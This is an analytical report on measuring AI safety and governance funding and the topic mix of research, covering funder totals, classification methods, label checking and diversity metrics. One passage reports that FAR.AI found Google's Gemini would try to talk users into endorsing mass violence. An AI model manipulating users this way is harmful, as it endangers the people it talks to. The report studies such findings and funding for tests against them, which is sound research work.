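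Some governance work is paid for by funders outside AI safety. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) searched for published independent audits and assessments of AI systems in use in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty from the past decade, and argued that the cause was a lack of funding more than a lack of skill. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned one of the audits, which examined software that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient is getting worse. Eticas, which published the paper, carries out such audits and would benefit from more funding for them. Still, an analyst who starts with the databases of AI safety funders will miss a development bank's grants, and so will not notice whether this work is growing or running short of money.

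### Three figures for one funder

Even the amount that Open Philanthropy gave in 2024 is uncertain. The tally lists $63.6 million. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) reports that Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50 million to technical AI safety research that year. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, put its 2024 commitments at $168 million across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding.

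If the $50 million and $168 million figures use the same definition of technical research, the other $118 million went to security and fieldbuilding. Security probably received the smaller part, since Berger wrote that it had lacked a clear owner inside the organization in recent years. Fieldbuilding had its own programme, which paid for courses, career advice and research mentorship under the heading of global catastrophic risks. Counting only grants labelled as AI would miss much of that programme, which is probably the main reason the tally is $104 million lower than Coefficient Giving's figure.

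Other donors may explain part of the gap. Open Philanthropy's database generally left out grants it advised for donors other than Good Ventures, and these other donors supplied about 15% of the funds it raised or directed in 2024. If the proportion was the same for AI, they account for about $25 million. Timing also matters, because the analyst updated the tally in January 2025, when some grants from late 2024 were probably still missing from the database, whereas Coefficient Giving was looking back from September 2026. Coefficient Giving also counted commitments, which can cover several years.

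Coefficient Giving's description of the $168 million does not mention governance grants, so its total for all AI work in 2024, and therefore the true gap, may have been larger. Subtracting Berger's $50 million for technical research from the tally's $63.6 million leaves $13.6 million, which could be far from what governance received. Some of the $50 million may not have been in the database in January 2025, and the analyst may have included some grants that Berger would call fieldbuilding.

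Replacing $63.6 million with $168 million in the table, and changing nothing else, raises Open Philanthropy's share to 78%. This probably overstates its dominance, because the other rows may also omit fieldbuilding and late grants. A total that includes fieldbuilding is still better for judging influence over research topics, because courses and fellowships help determine who becomes a researcher. A funder can affect a field's topics this way without paying for any papers.

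### Did the share rise in 2025?

Manifund lists $409 million of AI safety giving by Coefficient Giving in 2025, which is 72% of the total of about $566 million for the eight funders with figures above zero in its table. The $409 million combines $324.3 million from Coefficient Giving's main AI fund with $85.0 million from its general catastrophic risks fund. If only the AI fund counts, the share is 67%.

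The two tables cover different funders, so the rise from 57% to 67% or 72% isn't clear evidence of growing dominance. Manifund's table includes $60 million from Longview Philanthropy and $30 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, neither of which has a row in the 2024 tally. It leaves out the National Science Foundation and OpenAI's research grants, which the 2024 tally includes. It also has no 2025 figure for the Astralis Foundation, a British and Swedish funder that distributed more than $30 million in its first 18 months.

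The definitions differ as well. Coefficient Giving's two funds cover fieldbuilding that the 2024 tally probably missed, which by itself would push up the later share. Manifund counts the Survival and Flourishing Fund's whole $35 million, although some of it went to other causes. Manifund lists zero for the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes a $50 million fund, launched in 2025, that supports American non-profits as they explore uses of AI. Zero is defensible for a table of AI safety funding, but a table of all philanthropy on AI and society would need to include the $50 million.

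A fairer comparison takes each funder's two figures from the same source, which is possible for only three large funders. Longview's 2025 total was more than double its 2024 total, so the table gives an upper limit for 2024.

| Funder | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (technical safety, security and fieldbuilding) | $168 million | $351 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (all causes) | $41 million | $35 million |
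| Longview Philanthropy | under $30 million | $60 million |
| Coefficient Giving's share of the three | at least 70% | 79% |

On these figures, the share rose by at most nine percentage points, and it covers only three funders' money, not the whole field's. The best-supported change is in the amount Coefficient Giving committed to these areas, which more than doubled in a year.

Coefficient Giving's share may already be falling again, even though Manifund expects its giving to more than double. The amounts Manifund expects for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, including $1 billion (54%) from Coefficient Giving, $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation and $200 million from Longview. The 54% is rough because several of these amounts are targets and some money appears in more than one row.

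### Sorting the money by topic

Another analyst sorted the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round by cause rather than by funder. Using the websites of the 89 organizations that the fund recommended, the analyst assigned each organization to one or two causes based only on its work from the previous two years. The AI total was at least $28.2 million, counting only organizations that clearly worked mostly on AI, and at most $30.6 million, counting the full amount for every organization with some AI work. The midpoint, $29.4 million, is 86% of the $34.2 million total. Biosecurity was second, with $2.6 million.

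Publishing a minimum and a maximum is good practice, and the narrow range suggests that the 86% is reliable. However, the figure measures what recipients work on, and an organization's website may describe work that the grant did not support. The figure also treats AI as a single category, so a laboratory studying the inner workings of language models counts the same as an institute studying liability law. The analyst had the impression that the fund used to support a wider range of work, including on nuclear war, and that many earlier grantees had recently moved into AI. Grantees would be expected to change subject if the critics were right, but recent progress in AI could explain the change just as well.

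For governance specifically, the closest thing to a breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants is the account that Muehlhauser gave in 2020. It describes four kinds of work:

1. Research on how AI may develop, which capabilities could transform the world, and which nearer-term goals would make a good outcome more likely. Muehlhauser's example is Open Philanthropy's grants to GovAI.
2. Research and advocacy for goals that Open Philanthropy already thought worthwhile, such as better methods for establishing that an advanced AI system is safe to rely on.
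3. Field-building, including scholarships, career advice and, again, grants to GovAI.
4. Training and advice for governments and companies, for example through Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Wilson Center, a policy research organization in Washington.

The first kind of work reflects Open Philanthropy's uncertainty about which policies to support. Muehlhauser wrote that tighter regulation might reduce catastrophic risk, or might increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. Research on which policies would help was therefore an obvious thing to fund.

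Muehlhauser lists grants made at least partly for their effect on AI governance and warns that many of them support several kinds of work. He doesn't divide the money among the four kinds, which would be difficult because a grantee like GovAI falls under two of them. The four kinds also describe what grantees do rather than what they study. For example, a report on computer chips could belong to the first or the second, while a seminar on chips for congressional staff would belong to the fourth.

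In 2024, Open Philanthropy launched its first request for proposals in AI governance, a public call for applications on subjects the funder chooses. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* lists six: technical AI governance, policy development, the policies of leading AI companies, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. It excluded governance work unlikely to have major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI. A researcher who wanted to study biased hiring software would have had to argue for such relevance or look for money elsewhere. The call, which closed in January 2026, is clear evidence of the funder's preferences, but it gives no amounts for the six subjects.

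None of these breakdowns shows how much money went to each governance topic. An analyst could produce such figures by classifying grants one at a time, but the results would depend heavily on the classification rule. One easily defended rule is to sort grants by the most serious risk the work relates to, which is close to how Coefficient Giving chooses its grants. Another is to sort them by what the recipient studies or does, which is closer to what a reader of the resulting papers would see.

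The two rules give very different results for three real grants. Coefficient Giving renewed its funding for Epoch AI with $68 million to expand Epoch's data on AI progress and add work on the economics of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced AI, gave $1.95 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, describes a $500,000 grant to the research organization FAR.AI, which had found that Google's Gemini model would try to talk users into endorsing mass violence. The grant funds tests of manipulation that European Union regulators can use.

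| Grant | By the gravest risk involved | By what the recipient studies or does |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, $68 million | Catastrophic risk, because the data inform forecasts of transformative AI | Neither, because the data cover AI progress and economics in general |
| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, $1.95 million | Catastrophic risk, the funder's main concern | Both, because the association covers safety and ethics |
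| FAR.AI, $500,000 | Catastrophic risk, because manipulation could lead to mass violence | Present harm, because the tests cover models that people already use |

Under the first rule, all $70.45 million went to catastrophic risk. Under the second, with the association's grant split evenly, catastrophic risk received just under $1 million, or 1.4%, and present harms received about $1.5 million. Most of the difference comes from Epoch AI. The same thing would happen in a larger dataset, because a few large grants account for much of the money. In the 2023 analyst's figures, Open Philanthropy's average AI safety grant was $1.67 million, but its median grant was only about $257,000. The association's grant made up 28% of the $7.08 million in grants that the Future of Life Institute, a smaller funder, listed for 2025, so reclassifying it could move that share to another topic.

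Publishing a minimum and a maximum, as the analyst of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round did, would at least show this uncertainty. If the minimum for catastrophic risk included only grants that both rules place wholly in that category, the range for these three would be zero to the full $70.45 million.

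## How is the mix of topics in AI governance research measured?

Sorting papers by topic requires the same judgement calls as sorting grants, but an analyst first has to decide which papers count as AI governance research. The usual procedure has five steps: choose a publication database, write a search query, remove irrelevant papers, assign topics to the rest, and calculate each topic's share of each year's papers. The first three steps can determine much of the result.

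### Choosing the papers

Several recent mappings use Web of Science, a large index of journals and conference papers. Its records have abstracts, keywords and citations in a standard format, so they are easy to process by computer. Its main rival, Scopus, includes more conference proceedings and regional journals.

Debelak, Pevcin and Hržica (2026), in *AI spring and its regulation discourse*, ran the same query in both. Web of Science returned 209 publications from 2018 to 2025, and Scopus returned 298. The two databases also give very different growth rates. Between 2022 and 2025, annual publications rose from 19 to 86 in Web of Science, but from no more than 4 to 162 in Scopus. (The Scopus figure is shaky, because the paper's annual counts fall at least 25 short of its total of 298.)

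The query had four groups of terms, and a paper had to match at least one term from each. The first three groups covered AI, legal accountability and public governance. The fourth covered institutions and legal frameworks, namely the European Union, the EU AI Act, the OECD, the Council of Europe and international law. A paper on licensing advanced AI models under American law could easily fail to match the fourth group. Debelak and colleagues acknowledge that their query favours European and Western debates, and they describe the result as the formal strand of AI governance research rather than the whole field.

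Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *AI Governance in the Context of the EU AI Act*, searched Web of Science in October 2024. They combined general terms for AI and for governance or regulation with words for the kinds of system that the Act bans or treats as high-risk, such as predictive policing, biometric identification and software for managing workers. The search returned 1,048 records, and they removed 490 as irrelevant after reading the titles and abstracts. Some of the remaining papers appeared under more than one kind of system, so the final set contained 510 different papers.

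Skipping this screening can produce topics unrelated to the field. Debelak and colleagues removed duplicates and standardized names and keywords, but they do not report checking papers for relevance. One of their seven keyword clusters includes "advance directives", which are documents recording patients' wishes for future medical care. Screening doesn't remove every irrelevant paper. Kim and colleagues' final keyword network includes "self-regulated learning", which is about how students manage their own studies and may have entered through the search term "regulation".

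An analyst can also remove too many papers. *Semantic Mapping of AI-for-Government Research* (2025) began with 3,957 records on AI and government, of which 3,207 remained after basic cleaning. It then kept only papers whose abstracts closely resembled at least one other, leaving 1,811. This filter produces tidy clusters, but it's a bad way to measure the diversity of a field because it removes the most unusual papers.

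### Assigning topics

The simplest of the three common methods is keyword co-occurrence. A program counts how many papers contain each pair of keywords, links the frequent pairs, and looks for groups of keywords with many links between them. If "privacy", "consent" and "GDPR" (the EU's data protection law) often appear together, they form a group that the analyst might name "data protection".

Rare subjects tend to disappear in this process. Kim and colleagues found 1,478 keywords in their 510 papers, but kept only pairs that appeared together at least twice, which left 75 keywords. A keyword can also have several meanings. "Risk" might refer to a bank's loans or to human extinction, and "ethics" can apply to many subjects. Because the method groups keywords, not papers, the analyst needs another rule to assign papers to groups before calculating shares. Reading a sample of papers from each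 group is a good way to check whether they share a subject.

Topic models, which group documents by the words or meanings they share, use more of the text. The best-known older model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), represents each topic as a list of words with probabilities and each paper as a mixture of topics. Fitting the model means finding the topics that best account for the words in the papers. A paper on facial recognition might be 60% policing and 40% privacy, and averaging these fractions across papers gives each topic's share.

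With LDA, the analyst has to choose the number of topics in advance and name them afterwards. If the number is too low, LDA will merge a small subject into a larger one. Debelak and colleagues used seven topics, and words such as "legal", "data" and "governance" rank highly in several of them, which makes the topics hard to tell apart.

BERTopic, a newer method, uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups texts with similar numbers and picks out typical words for each group. It can put papers on "job losses" and "unemployment" together even if they share few words. However, it leaves some papers ungrouped, and the analyst has to drop them or move them to the nearest group. The analyst also sets a minimum group size. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) used a minimum of 100 papers, which is sensible for a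 huge collection but would prevent a governance topic with 60 papers from getting its own group.

Tests comparing LDA and BERTopic have produced conflicting results. Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, compared the models' topics with themes that a legal researcher had identified by hand in the AI Act and an earlier set of EU ethics guidelines. They found BERTopic more accurate and easier to interpret, although about 14% of the 227 groups it produced across their eight policy documents were too incoherent to use. *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026) compared the models' automatic scores on research about AI bias. LDA scored 0.36 and BERTopic 0.02 on a measure of how well a topic's words fit together. Expert reading is the better test for this purpose,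 but Golpayegani and colleagues applied it to laws and guidelines, so an analyst of governance research would still have to repeat it on research papers.

The third method is to write a definition of each topic and have a language model apply the definitions to every title and abstract. A language model can use context, for example to tell whether "alignment" means lining up two images or making an AI system follow human values. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used this method on 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. The first pass picked out 8,374 papers that might be about AI ethics or AI safety, and the second confirmed 6,408 of them.

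Silva and Oduro call their definitions of ethics and safety their main design decision. They counted research on social bias in language models as ethics unless the paper treated it mainly as a safety problem with advanced models. They counted research on making ordinary AI systems reliable or explainable as neither ethics nor safety. When they compared their results with a separate classification by Roytburg and Miller, the ethics labels agreed closely, but Roytburg and Miller's safety category was larger because it included reliability and explainability. Both definitions of safety are defensible, but they would give different shares for safety research.

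Language models also make plain errors. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* uses a language model to sort about 1,000 governance documents, mostly from the US government, by the risks they cover. The model misapplied the category "governance failure" so badly that the researchers could not use the result. They also found that the model tended to label a document as covering a risk when it merely contained governance language. This error would be a serious problem in classifying governance research, because nearly every abstract contains such language.

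### Checking the labels by hand

To measure these errors, people have to label a sample of papers without seeing the model's answers. Two figures then describe the model's accuracy on a topic. *Precision* is the fraction of papers assigned to the topic that belong there, and *recall* is the fraction of papers belonging to the topic that the model found. With both, the analyst can correct a count:

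estimated true count = papers assigned × precision / recall

*When AI Meets Science* (2026) gives realistic values for precision and recall. Three people read each abstract in a sample and judged whether the research methods it mentioned were AI methods. The model had a precision of 83.0% and a recall of 96.2% against the labels they agreed on. If it assigned 100 items to the AI category, the best estimate of the true number would be about 86. The people agreed with one another only 75.4% of the time, so the labels used to check the model are also uncertain.

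A constant error changes the level of a topic's share but not its trend. An error that grows over time is much worse because it can create a false trend. Suppose 63 papers are really about catastrophic risk in both 2021 and 2025, and the model finds all of them. If its precision falls from 90% to 70%, perhaps because more authors mention catastrophic risk in passing, it will label 70 papers as being about catastrophic risk in 2021 and 90 in 2025. The topic will seem to have grown by 29% when it has not grown. The hand-coded sample therefore needs enough papers from every year to detect such changes in precision.

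Many checks are too small for this. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents before classifying more than 950 governance documents.

Checking the labels with a second language model takes less human work, but the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. Silva and Oduro used a second model, and one of the two researchers then labelled every sampled case where the models disagreed. These labels matched the original ones in 96 of 131 cases. This procedure can't reveal errors that both models made. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that such errors are a real risk. It used language models to label instructions written for AI programming tools and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is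 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Models scored 0.67 to 0.80 with one another, but only 0.46 to 0.52 with human coders.

### What the mappings found

Education is the largest subject in the study by Kim and colleagues, with 186 papers. AI that manipulates people's choices follows with 86, then worker management and the exploitation of vulnerable groups with 64 each. The best-connected keywords include education, ethics, ChatGPT and privacy.

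In the 209 papers that Debelak and colleagues collected, the most common keywords after "artificial intelligence" are law, transparency, governance and management. They found accountability and human rights, among other themes, to be both central and well developed. *Semantic Mapping of AI-for-Government Research* describes a literature on changes in public administration, ethics and accountability, citizens' trust, healthcare and education.

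Catastrophic risk is not among the leading themes listed in any of the three. If "the field" means all academic research on AI governance, this is evidence against the strongest version of the critics' charge, that funders turned the whole field away from present harms. Work on law, privacy and accountability grew fast while Open Philanthropy was making large grants. The number of papers in Debelak and colleagues' Web of Science collection rose from 3 in 2018 to 86 in 2025.

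But the queries made this result likely. Debelak and colleagues used "transparency", "accountability" and "governance" as search terms, so it isn't surprising that these words are common in the papers they found. Kim and colleagues searched for particular uses of AI, such as grading students, so they were unlikely to find much work on the dangers of advanced general-purpose models. These studies show that there is a substantial literature on present harms, but they can't be used to measure catastrophic risk's share of the field, because that requires a query that finds papers on present harms and on catastrophic risk equally well.

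Silva and Oduro's classification comes closer because it covers safety and ethics papers from the same conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, which rose from 318 to 1,213. Only about 3% of the papers from those six years fall into the governance categories, where ethics papers outnumber safety papers by 183 to 28, or more than six to one. Most of the safety papers study how models work inside, how to attack them or how to train them to behave, so the rise in safety papers mainly reflects growth in technical research.

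### Reports and preprints

Much of the governance work that philanthropists fund never appears in a journal. Think tanks publish reports on their own websites, and researchers post preprints (papers released before peer review) or essays on online forums. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that relying on Web of Science limits their coverage of preprints and non-English research. If Open Philanthropy's grantees publish mainly in these forms, a journal index will miss the work that worries the critics.

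The invented counts below show how much this could matter.

| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal papers on catastrophic risk | 10 | 30 |
| Journal papers on present harms | 90 | 270 |
| Reports and preprints on catastrophic risk | 10 | 120 |
| Reports and preprints on present harms | 10 | 30 |
| Catastrophic risk's share, journals only | 10% | 10% |
| Catastrophic risk's share, all publications | 17% | 33% |

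An analyst who counted only journal articles would find no change in the mix of topics, but one who also counted reports and preprints would find that the share of work on catastrophic risk had doubled.

Adding reports can lead to double counting, because the same study may appear as a report, a preprint and a journal article. If 20 of the 120 reports and preprints on catastrophic risk in 2025 were early versions of that year's journal papers, counting each study once would lower the topic's share from 33% to 30%. The analyst also has to decide whether a short forum post should count as much as a long report. Old reports can also disappear when an organization closes or rebuilds its website, which makes the counts for early years too low.

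The choice of organizations is probably the biggest threat to a fair count of topics. An analyst who collects reports only from grantees in AI safety databases will find many on catastrophic risk, because the databases list grantees for working on that topic. The count also has to include reports from groups concerned with present harms, such as AlgorithmWatch.

Preprint archives cover some research that peer-reviewed journals leave out. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) used arXiv, which is popular with AI researchers, and argued that it may reflect a wider range of views and techniques because papers do not have to pass peer review. But arXiv is strongest in technical subjects and doesn't collect think tanks' web pages or forum posts.

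### Measuring narrowing

A field narrows when its papers become concentrated in fewer topics. One common measure of the opposite, diversity, is Shannon entropy:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Here p₁ is the first topic's share of all papers, p₂ is the second's, and so on, and ln is the natural logarithm. The entropy H is zero if every paper is on one topic and highest if all topics have equal shares. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power H gives the "effective number" of topics, which is how many equally common topics would have the same entropy.

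Imagine a field with 100 papers, 25 each on discrimination, privacy, jobs and catastrophic risk. All four shares are 0.25, so H = ln 4 = 1.39 and the effective number is 4. Five years later the field has 300 papers, with 30 on each of the first three topics and 210 on catastrophic risk. The shares are now 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7:

H = 3 × (0.1 × 2.303) + 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.94

The effective number of topics has fallen to about 2.6, although every topic grew. Even the three smaller ones went from 25 papers to 30. The field narrowed only because catastrophic risk grew much faster than the rest.

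Entropy doesn't depend on which topic has which share, so H would still be 0.94 if privacy had 210 papers and catastrophic risk had 30. It can also rise during the shift towards safety that critics dislike. Among Silva and Oduro's confirmed papers, ethics fell from 90% in 2020 to 49% in 2025 and safety made up the rest. Because the two shares became nearly equal, the effective number of categories rose from 1.4 to 2.0, which counts as greater diversity. The choice of denominator also matters, since ethics rose from 4.6% to 6.0% as a share of all papers at the conferences.

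The result also depends on how finely the analyst divides the topics. Suppose the analyst splits the 210 papers on catastrophic risk, out of the 300 imagined earlier, into seven topics of 30 each, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The field then has ten equal topics, and the effective number rises from 2.6 to 10. An analyst could make the same field look narrow or broad by splitting one side of the debate more finely than the other.

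Some measures reduce this problem by accounting for how different the topics are, so that seven varieties of catastrophic risk add less diversity than seven unrelated subjects. Klinger and colleagues used two such measures alongside entropy. They also repeated the analysis with LDA, using randomly chosen numbers of topics between 200 and 400, and with equal samples of 1,000 papers from each year. Equal samples matter because a year with three papers, like 2018 in the collection of Debelak and colleagues, can't contain much variety. In most versions of the analysis, the diversity of AI research rose in the 2010s and then levelled off, with some signs of decline. The data cover AI research in general and end in August 2020, before ChatGPT and the surge in governance papers that followed it.

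## What appears when funding data and publication data are put together?

To compare funded and unfunded research, an analyst has to link papers to their sources of funding. The analyst can use the acknowledgements in a paper, the authors' employer, or the recipient named in a grant. All three methods miss some funded papers and credit others to the wrong funder.

### Acknowledgements, employers and named recipients

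An acknowledgement is the most direct evidence of funding because the authors state who paid. The Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, wants each acknowledgement to give the funder's name, a grant number, the funded authors and the funder's connection with the paper. Publishers can deposit these details with Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications that supplies other databases. But *Open funder metadata is essential for true research transparency* (de Jonge, Rieck and Ancion, 2025) reports that dozens of publishers deposit no funding information or cover only some of their journals.

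Kramer and de Jonge (2026), in *Funding metadata in OpenAlex*, measured gaps in funding data using 5,004 papers that the Dutch Research Council had funded. In February 2026 OpenAlex, a large free database of research, had funding information for 78.0% of them. Scopus had it for 78.1%, Dimensions for 81.1%, and Web of Science for 83.1%. Crossref had it for 67% in 2022. These figures count every paper for which a database lists a funder, even the wrong one. Crossref correctly named the Dutch Research Council for only 53% of the papers.

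Coverage of AI governance research is probably worse. OpenAlex finds many funders by searching the full text of articles, but in this sample it had processed only 7% of the articles that were free only in a repository, and none of those behind paywalls. Reports on a think tank's website may not be in the database. OpenAlex is also collecting grant records directly from funders and had 11.5 million by early 2026, but it still had to match individual grant numbers to papers.

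Missing acknowledgements make funded and unfunded research look more alike than they are. Suppose a funder supported 100 papers, 60 of them on catastrophic risk, and 20 of another 100 papers without its money were on catastrophic risk. The true difference is 40 percentage points. If a database misses the funder in a random 22 of the funded papers, those papers join the unfunded group and raise its share of papers on catastrophic risk to 27%, so the difference shrinks to 33 points. If it misses the funder in 60, the difference shrinks to 25 points. Errors that aren't random can distort the comparison more. For example, grantees might publish their work on catastrophic risk mainly in reports without acknowledgements, and the database would then miss the papers that matter most to the comparison.

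Papers often don't mention general support. A researcher on GovAI's payroll may never have applied for a grant and so may have no funder to acknowledge, yet about three-quarters of the money that Open Philanthropy's database lists for GovAI was general support.

An analyst can estimate a funder's share of a paper from its authors' employers, treating every paper by an organization's staff as partly paid for by its donors. Open Philanthropy supplied roughly 75% of Epoch AI's income in 2025, so a paper from that year with two Epoch AI authors out of four would count as 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 of an Open Philanthropy paper. The calculation assumes that the money covered the same share of every project, which is doubtful when other clients commission some of them. It also misses grants that professors on university salaries use to pay research assistants.

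Grants that name a person allow a closer match. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* lists $116,072 in September 2023 for Sam Marks to work in David Bau's laboratory on interpretability, the study of how AI models work inside. An analyst could look up everything Marks and Bau published afterwards, but crediting all of Bau's later papers to Open Philanthropy would be a mistake. Bau also leads a project at Northeastern, funded with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF), to build a platform that lets researchers examine models' internal computations.

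### Do funding and attention move together?

The broadest comparison of AI safety funding with publications avoids these problems by not linking papers to grants. In July 2026, an independent analyst published a history of the field from 2005 to June 2026, built from 323 events such as grants, new organizations and major papers. The analyst recorded each event's source and assigned each event to one of 18 research directions. For 23 directions, the analyst also measured attention by counting arXiv preprints with chosen keywords in their titles or abstracts. The grants in the collection total $763.6 million, of which $680.0 million is assigned to a particular direction.

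The analyst then matched money to papers by topic. For each direction the comparison is:

gap = papers / (field's average papers per dollar × the direction's grant money)

A gap of 1 means that a research direction has as many papers as its funding would predict, and a gap above 1 means that it has more. Interpretability had the largest gap in the collection, at 36.9. Governance had fewer papers than its funding would predict, as did scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to check) and agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealized agents).

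The analyst concluded that money and attention are systematically mismatched. Figures for the whole field seem to support this. The number of AI safety preprints rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, whereas Open Philanthropy's recorded giving to technical safety fell from $81.7 million in 2021 to about $28 million in 2024. Part of that fall is an artefact, because the analyst took the 2024 figure from a different source with a different way of counting. Berger put that year's technical commitments at roughly $50 million.

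The interpretability result is less reliable still. It depends on a total of $1.04 million in grants, but Open Philanthropy gave Northeastern $1,095,017 for interpretability research in 2024 alone. That grant cannot be in the total at its full value. Open Philanthropy made at least nine other interpretability grants:

| Funder | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Eleuther AI | $2,642,273 |
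| Open Philanthropy | Northeastern University (2024) | $1,095,017 |
| Open Philanthropy | Harvard University | $1,000,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group | $737,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | Northeastern University (2022) | $562,128 |
| Open Philanthropy | Leap Labs | $230,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | Northeastern University (2023) | $116,072 |
| Open Philanthropy | FAR AI, for a more interpretable type of model | $100,000 |
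| Open Philanthropy | Neel Nanda | $70,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | FAR AI | $50,000 |
| Total | | $6,602,490 |

If the field's average stays the same, adding only the 2024 Northeastern grant to the analyst's total cuts the gap from 37-fold to about 18-fold. Using the $6.6 million in the table instead cuts it to about 6-fold, and adding the NSF's $9 million to that cuts it to about 2.5-fold. There is a good case for including the NSF money because the analyst's collection includes other government programmes.

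None of these is the true gap, because the other directions probably have missing grants too. The collection has only 79 grant entries, averaging almost $10 million, while Manifund's Trace database has over 4,900 grants. A collection of major events will leave out small grants, and nine of the ten grants in the table were for less than $1.1 million. Interpretability may still have more papers than expected from its funding, but the figure of 37 mostly reflects which grants the analyst recorded.

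For governance, the bigger problem is missing papers. The analyst counted Open Philanthropy's grant of $55 million over five years to found CSET in 2019, but a count of arXiv preprints misses most of CSET's reports. Funding for think tanks will look unproductive by this measure even if the think tanks publish a lot. The "governance" category in this collection is also wider than research, because it includes laws and international summits.

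The claim that governance money ran ahead of governance publications rests on totals for the whole period, so it doesn't show which came first. The analyst's yearly totals for governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020. The total more than doubled to $3.6 million the next year, reached $10.3 million in 2022, and then climbed to $18.4 million in 2023. The analyst describes the growth in those last three years as an explosion after ChatGPT, but most of the 2022 money must have come before ChatGPT's release on November 30 of that year. The yearly figures also seem to leave out CSET's grant, which comes to $11 million a year if spread evenly over 2019 to 2023. Including it this way changes the increase between 2020 and 2023 from twelvefold to just over twofold ($12.5 million to $29.4 million) and moves the first big jump to 2019.

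### Topics in company and university papers

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared papers by employer. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). A keyword search followed by a check with an OpenAI model identified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. The model then put each paper into one of eight categories:

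- testing and evaluation
- alignment
- risks after a product's release
- ethics and bias
- safety of AI agents
- interpretability and transparency
- policy and governance
- privacy and security

When a paper had authors from several institutions, Strauss and colleagues split the credit among the institutions by number of authors. By this count, the universities had 3,578 generative AI papers and the companies had 1,527. Company safety research increasingly focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while universities came to do almost all the research on ethics and bias. The companies consistently gave policy and governance low priority.

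Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for words connected with high-risk uses and problems. They found such words in 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers, and concluded that companies severely neglect these areas. Dividing their counts by each group's total gives a more mixed picture:

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
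| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Accuracy | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and other behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

Universities give a larger share of their papers to medicine, misinformation and finance, companies give a larger share to accuracy, and the shares are about equal in the other four areas. The searches were also crude, counting any paper with "financial" in its abstract under finance. Only 18% of the finance papers were safety research, so most may have been about using AI in finance rather than about its risks.

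None of these differences measures the effect of a funder. Someone who already wants to study discrimination may choose to work at a university, and someone who already wants to train large models may choose a company. Companies also have computing power and user data that universities lack, and they can keep awkward findings private, so they may be researching topics that are missing from their papers.

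The two groups aren't divided by funder either. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $5.6 million to a centre for AI safety at Berkeley, so it has grantees in both. Strauss and colleagues suggest that a philosophy of existential risk shaped company research and later reached universities through centres like Berkeley's. This is close to the critics' charge, but Strauss and colleagues can't test it with their data because they did not record who funded each paper. They also left out think tanks such as GovAI and RAND, which do much of the governance work that philanthropists support.

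Their own paper shows how little you can learn about funding from an author's employer. The four authors worked at the Social Science Research Council, University College London and the publisher O'Reilly Media. Only a footnote discloses philanthropic funding from the Omidyar Network and the Sloan and McGovern foundations. The footnote doesn't give grant numbers or specify which authors the money supported, so it meets only the first of the four recommendations for acknowledgements.

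### Professors with technology company money

An older study recorded funding but not topics. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared large technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's earlier funding of health research. They used personal websites and CVs to check whether computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto had ever received a grant or award from one of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI.

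Abdalla and Abdalla could determine the funding of 149 professors, of whom 77 (52%) had received company money. Of the 33 who had published at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, 19 (58%) had. When they also counted company jobs and support during graduate study, the number rose to 32 of the 33.

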